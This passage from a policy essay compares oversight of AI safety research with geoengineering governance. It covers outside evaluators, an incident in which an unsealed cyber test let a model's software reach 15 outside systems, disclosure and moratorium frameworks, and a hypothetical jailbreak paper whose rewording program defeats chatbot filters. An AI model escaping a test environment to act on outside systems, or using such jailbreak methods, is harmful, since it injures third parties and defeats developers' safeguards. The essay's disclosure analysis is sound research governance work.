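Gyges is right about authority. METR sees far more of Anthropic's work than most outsiders do, but the Harvard committee had more influence over whether the work it reviewed went ahead, because the researchers had agreed to wait for the committee. No AI company in these cases had made a similar promise to an outside reviewer. An embedded evaluator who thought a test was unsafe could object and later publish the objection, but the test might already have finished.

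The reviews can still be useful. In May METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the company prepared a revised version. Reviewers with access to training decisions could also catch problems that tests on a finished model miss. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some extra alignment exercises and one without. It chose the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. An outsider with no stake in the product might have given more weight to that version's slightly worse results on the alignment tests.

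The British institute tests the model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on a company's report. It reported on its own incident within a week of Anthropic's first disclosure, but the incident also showed that a reviewer can be the one running the dangerous test, so outside testers need the same containment checks as developers. In a security update, METR (2026) says it found no evidence of models hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own tests. The update also describes two attacks on METR by outsiders earlier in the year. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several companies' secrets will attract more attempts.

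### Whether approval would slow the defenders

Security researchers have good reason to worry about another layer of approval. They test models partly to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and attackers don't wait for approval. The PHP flaws came under attack before the fixes were ready. If a review takes two months, a developer may release a model before anyone has finished testing it, or researchers may test less. In geoengineering, for example, the SPICE team's grant was due to end before the team could have met its panel's conditions.

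Anthropic's response to the incidents gives a rough idea of how much time safety fixes can take. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, and by 31 August both its internal and external tests were running again with new monitors. The pause lasted less than six weeks, and Anthropic spent most of it building protections that it should need to build only once. Losing that time still mattered when models were improving so quickly.

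The delay would be much shorter if reviewers approved a test environment instead of each experiment. Researchers could then run thousands of exercises in it, provided they repeated the technical check and didn't connect the environment to anything new. Only the few tests that need live access to outside systems would go to a panel, which should have a fixed deadline. A team repairing a flaw that criminals are already using could start immediately and have its precautions reviewed afterwards.

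The speed of attackers doesn't justify an unsealed test either. The people responsible were trying to measure a danger, but that didn't make the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software any safer. Defenders can work quickly inside a sealed network, and checking the seal takes far less time than finding and notifying the victims after it fails.

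## What written rules require in each field, tried on one AI paper

After an AI test, the researchers have to decide what to publish and whether anyone else should have a say. Both AI and geoengineering have written rules or proposals relevant to this decision. In geoengineering, the most detailed texts aren't binding, and the one text that would bind governments isn't in force. In AI, the law places duties on large developers but has little to do with what outside researchers publish.

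### Principles without penalties

The Oxford Principles are still voluntary. A House of Commons committee endorsed them in 2010, but Parliament never made them law, and a researcher who ignores them risks little more than criticism.

In March 2010, scientists and policy experts met to discuss geoengineering research at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers made recommendations that largely match the Oxford Principles, but also wanted governments to settle who is responsible and liable for large-scale experiments. The 1975 meeting led to enforceable rules for DNA research, but the 2010 recommendations did not lead to similar rules for geoengineering.

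The American Geophysical Union published an ethical framework for climate intervention research in 2024. Its five principles are responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and informed governance. The framework is voluntary, but the union publishes several journals that carry geoengineering research, so it could refuse papers from teams that ignored the framework.

Medical journals used this power in 2005, when an international committee of medical editors began requiring researchers who wanted to publish the results of a clinical trial to list it in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a report on how the United States should run solar geoengineering research, treats this as a precedent for a public registry of such research. *Reflecting Sunlight* leaves some basic choices open, including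 whether registration should be compulsory and whether it should cover computer models as well as field experiments.

The committee also considered permits for outdoor experiments, because US law left large gaps. Researchers could do all their indoor work, and some outdoor experiments, without telling the public or the government. A law on weather modification required anyone trying to change the atmosphere to report it, but not to get a permit. The National Academies also found that no government, professional society or similar institution had formally adopted a code of conduct for the field. The American Geophysical Union's framework partly filled that gap three years later.

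### Treaties and moratoria

In October 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small scientific studies in controlled settings. The decision is only an invitation, although people often call it a moratorium. The United States has never joined the convention.

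A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, would have more force, but it has not taken effect. It would ban ocean fertilisation, such as the iron release off Haida Gwaii, except for research with a national permit. Two thirds of the treaty's more than 50 members must accept it first. IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the United Nations shipping agency, lists nine countries that had done so by 2025. Once in force, the amendment would bind only the countries that accept it. For now, members rely on resolutions from 2008 and 2010, under which they should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate research.

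The amendment would do little about solar geoengineering even if it came into force. It controls only the activities it lists, and ocean fertilisation is the only one listed. Governments could add marine cloud brightening, and they are considering several other techniques. The amendment covers placing material in the sea, so it doesn't apply to SAI, which puts material into the stratosphere.

Supporters of the Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that began in 2022, want governments to agree to stop funding the development of solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, and never deploy the technology.

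These texts are easier to judge by what a moratorium is supposed to achieve. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, studied twelve past moratoria and found three main purposes:

- **Risk management.** People stop a poorly understood activity while they assess the danger and develop controls, as biologists did with recombinant DNA.
- **Principled conflict.** Opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its risks, and accept a moratorium because they can't get a permanent ban. Restrictions on fetal research in the United States are an example.
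- **Bargaining.** Parties agree to avoid tempting but provocative acts while they negotiate, as the nuclear powers did when they paused weapons tests.

A risk-management moratorium has to stop the dangerous activity without stopping the research needed to understand it. Outsiders also have to trust the conditions for ending the moratorium. The pause on recombinant DNA met both requirements. Scientists later led a similar pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but outsiders thought the accompanying controls were too permissive and became more worried. US funding agencies then imposed a broader pause.

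The biodiversity decision reads like a risk-management moratorium, but the countries that adopted it didn't assign anyone to decide when the science was adequate, so it has no clear way to end. The Non-Use Agreement is closer to a moratorium based on principle. Many of its supporters think no fair system could govern solar geoengineering, and better measurements of how particles grow would not change their minds. Herzog and Parson expected a moratorium based mainly on principle to be unsustainable, because people would increasingly weigh the risks of geoengineering against the damage from climate change.

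They saw more promise in a bargaining moratorium among the dozen or so countries able to act alone. It would cover acts that alarm other countries, including physically harmless acts such as withholding information about what a country can do. They suggested a ten-year term that the countries could renew.

### What the AI texts require

Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a detailed code in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The code includes a ladder with four levels of disclosure.

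| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data, methods of evaluation and overall results |
| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders only |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

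A team may need more than one level, because the last concerns timing and the others concern who can see what.

Before a team withholds anything, the code's committee, made up of the lead researcher and independent reviewers, completes a five-part form. The members state who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. They should refuse the restriction if any part is missing. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

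Navaie also tested how often alignment researchers have their work independently checked. In a pilot study of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share that did runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie coded all ten alone, and a paper can't cite a replication published later, so the pilot could miss some checks. The results of a second exercise, which scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2, are less clear. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the results table gives three of the four groups averages between 0.75 and 1.

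*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has not adopted. Authors would list each claim they make about the safety of a leading model and place the evidence for it in one of three tiers. Evidence would be public by default. If publishing it would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes could examine it instead. If the panel couldn't see it either, authors could mention the claim as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

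This last rule gives authors a reason to let somebody examine their tests, because a company that shows its tests to nobody can still publish, but with a weaker conclusion. The panel would begin with a trial of at most five papers at each conference, so it could examine only a small share of the field's work.

MLCommons already follows a written policy for its tests of open-weight systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from about 11% to about 19%, and that role-play was among the most effective attacks. MLCommons withheld the prompts, templates and code from publication but keeps them for approved auditors. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks. MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. Withholding the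 prompts also protects the test, because developers could train their models to recognise published prompts without making them safer in general.

Current AI law mostly regulates developers. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. A model counts as one of these if training it takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB-53 sets its threshold ten times higher, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note. Neither law requires a university team that has found a jailbreak to tell the developer or wait before publishing, although other laws, such as those on computer misuse, may limit how the team tests models.

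The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may help companies handle reports of jailbreaks better, but the accord doesn't bind the outsiders who find the jailbreaks.

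| Text | What it demands | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Principles, Asilomar recommendations, American Geophysical Union framework | Openness and public involvement | Nobody | Criticism |
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | No geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until the science is adequate | Nobody | Nothing |
| London Protocol amendment, 2013 | No ocean fertilisation except permitted research | Countries that accept it, once it is in force | Penalties under each country's own law |
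| National Academies' proposals, 2021 | A registry, a code of conduct and permits | Nobody yet | Would depend on journals, funders and legislators |
| Non-Use Agreement | No public funding, outdoor experiments, patents or deployment | Nobody yet | Not settled |
| Navaie's code | Independent checks, and a reasoned record of anything withheld | Nobody yet | Would depend on who adopts it |
| NeurIPS proposal | Evidence for safety claims, public or confidential | Authors, if the conference adopts it | A request for revision, a weaker assessment or rejection |
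| MLCommons policy | Attack details withheld but open to approved auditors | MLCommons | Criticism |
| EU AI Act and California's SB-53 | Assessment and control of serious risks | Developers of the largest models | Fines |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Companies that volunteered | No legal penalty |

### An invented paper

Suppose a university team writes a program that rewords forbidden requests until a chatbot answers them. The program works on models from four companies. Three of the companies run their models on their own computers, and the fourth has released its model for anyone to download. In the team's tests, each reworded request succeeds 60% of the time.

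The team tells the companies, and the three that run their own models add filters that cut the success rate to 15%. Nobody knows how to reduce it further without blocking many harmless requests. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten versions has an 80% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.85^10). The filters are still useful because they stop casual users, and the companies can watch for repeated attempts. Already downloaded copies of the fourth model remain as vulnerable as before.

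#### Registration

A public registry would need a sealed section for this paper. If the team had to describe its method publicly before starting, other people could try the idea months before any company had a filter. The team could instead give the full plan to a registrar, who would record the date and publish only a general entry, such as "tests of chatbot safeguards, four developers, 200 requests". When the paper appeared, the registrar could check that the team had reported all four models and all 200 requests.

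This would reveal whether the team had left out a model that resisted the attack. Such a result may show other developers what to copy. A dated record could also protect the team's credit for the discovery and so reduce the pressure to publish first. The registry would miss jailbreaks that people find by accident, but the team could still register before testing such a jailbreak systematically.

#### Independent review

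Both AI proposals focus on researchers who want to withhold something. Navaie's committee meets when a team wants to restrict material. In the NeurIPS proposal, public release is the default, and the confidential panel checks whether the evidence is sensitive enough to restrict. Neither process would require the university team to ask anyone before posting its whole program.

The SPICE team needed a panel's approval to fly its balloon, whereas the AI proposals call for review when a team wants to withhold findings. They do so out of concern that companies will make safety claims and hide the evidence. That is a real problem, but the proposals don't address the unilateralist's curse, in which an optimistic researcher publishes what everyone else would have kept private. The committee should therefore also meet whenever a team plans to publish an attack method that has no full fix, and the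 lead researcher should not be able to overrule the other members.

The written rules also don't fit attack papers well. The NeurIPS proposal covers papers that draw conclusions about whether safeguards are adequate. It would cover the team's paper if the paper concluded that the four models were unsafe to deploy, but perhaps not if it only reported a 60% success rate. The program would be equally dangerous either way. A rule for attack methods should depend on what a reader could do with the paper, regardless of its conclusions.

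Navaie's code has a similar gap. It requires independent verification, or a serious outside attempt to break the result, when researchers claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. A paper about an attack makes no such claim, so it would probably fall under lighter rules, which require the team to provide everything another researcher needs to repeat the work (here, the attack program). An independent reviewer could instead run the program privately on a sample of the requests and publish only whether the success rate was similar.

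#### Consultation

The National Academies describe five levels of public engagement, from giving people information to letting them make the decision, as patients do when they consent to a trial. The team can't reach the highest level because nobody can identify everyone its paper might harm.

The team can consult organisations that deal with the harm without showing them the prompts. MLCommons asked child-safety experts about its plans for reporting on child sexual exploitation. The experts said that results for each AI system would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons still withheld those results this time, but the consultation affected its publication plans, and it expects to publish them in future. The university team could similarly ask banks whether a warning about the downloadable model would help them, and what it should include.

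The companies should be able to comment on the paper and correct mistakes, but none should be able to block it, because their interest in avoiding embarrassment is too strong.

#### Delayed publication

Researchers who delay a paper about a flaw usually wait until the fix is ready, which here would mean waiting indefinitely. A publication delay is a small risk-management moratorium, so it needs a clear purpose and an end that outsiders can trust. Its purpose could be to give the companies time to add filters and the fourth company time to warn its users. Sixty days might be enough. An independent reviewer could extend the delay once if a company showed that its next filter would make a large difference.

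The team should also agree in advance to publish sooner if someone else releases the method or criminals begin to use it. The early release could leave out the program, which defenders may not need.

The companies are also competitors, so the delay somewhat resembles a bargaining moratorium. The first company to add a filter might want the paper published while its rivals were still exposed, and the slowest might keep asking for more time. Setting a single date for all four would be easier to defend than negotiating separately with each.

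People who use downloaded copies of the fourth model benefit least from the delay. They can protect themselves only if they know about the problem, so the team and the company should warn them before the full paper appears, even though attackers will also learn that a weakness exists.

#### Managed access

After the delay, the team could publish its results and a general account of the method, and give the program only to vetted people. Developers need it to test new filters, and other researchers need it to check the result. This matches controlled access in Navaie's ladder. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes, METR or secure university laboratories could hold such material for the conference. Any of these would be better than the four companies, which have an interest in who sees evidence of their models' weaknesses.

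Managed access fails if the general account is enough to rebuild the program. The team can check this before publication by giving the draft to a capable programmer who hasn't seen the code but may use ordinary AI tools. If the programmer produces a working attack in two days, withholding the program will stop only the least skilled attackers. The team then has to remove more of the explanation, which makes the paper less useful to defenders, or accept that the method will soon be public. The written proposals for AI don't include this test, though it would take little effort.

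#### A note of what is missing

Readers should be able to see what the team has withheld and why. A public note needs little change from the versions that Navaie and MLCommons describe. For this paper, it could read:

> The authors have withheld the program, the reworded requests and the success rate for each company. The program still works on one downloadable model, and filters on the other three stop only some attempts. A named institute holds the material and accepts applications from developers and safety researchers. Three named reviewers approved this decision on 4 May and will reconsider it by 4 November.

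With the note, critics know whom to question and when to ask again. The note does not prove the reasons are good, so it works best alongside an independent review. It should appear only after the companies have had time to add their filters.

### Who could make the team comply

Each of these steps takes time, and a rival that skips them can publish first. Navaie recognises this problem and suggests three ways to reduce it. Conferences could refuse papers that don't meet the code, funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for independent checks, and regulators could write similar requirements into existing rules. Medical editors used the first approach to make registration normal, by refusing papers whose authors had skipped it.

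| Step | Result for the invented paper | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Works if the details stay sealed | Conferences and funders |
| Independent review | Works if it also covers plans to publish everything | Universities, employers and funders |
| Consultation | Fails for everyone at risk, but works with organisations that handle the harm | Funders |
| Delayed publication | Works for a limited time, with a fixed end | Universities, employers and funders |
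| Managed access | Works only if readers can't easily rebuild the program | Universities, employers and funders |
| Public note | Works almost unchanged | Conferences and journals |

AI conferences have less control over dangerous details than medical journals have over registration. A medical editor can ask whether researchers registered a trial before it began. But AI researchers often post a paper online before a conference has reviewed it, and rejecting the paper months later doesn't remove its program from other people's computers. The prospect of rejection could still deter researchers who need the publication for their careers, but it would not deter an anonymous user who posts jailbreaks for fun, and neither field's written rules cover that person.

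A check before release therefore has to come from an institution with authority over the team, such as its university, employer or funder. Many universities already have boards that can stop a study involving people before it starts. Research on chatbots usually has no human subjects, so the team's paper might never reach such a board. A university could close this gap by requiring approval before its staff release an attack method that has no full fix, as long as the board had suitable experts and had to decide within days.
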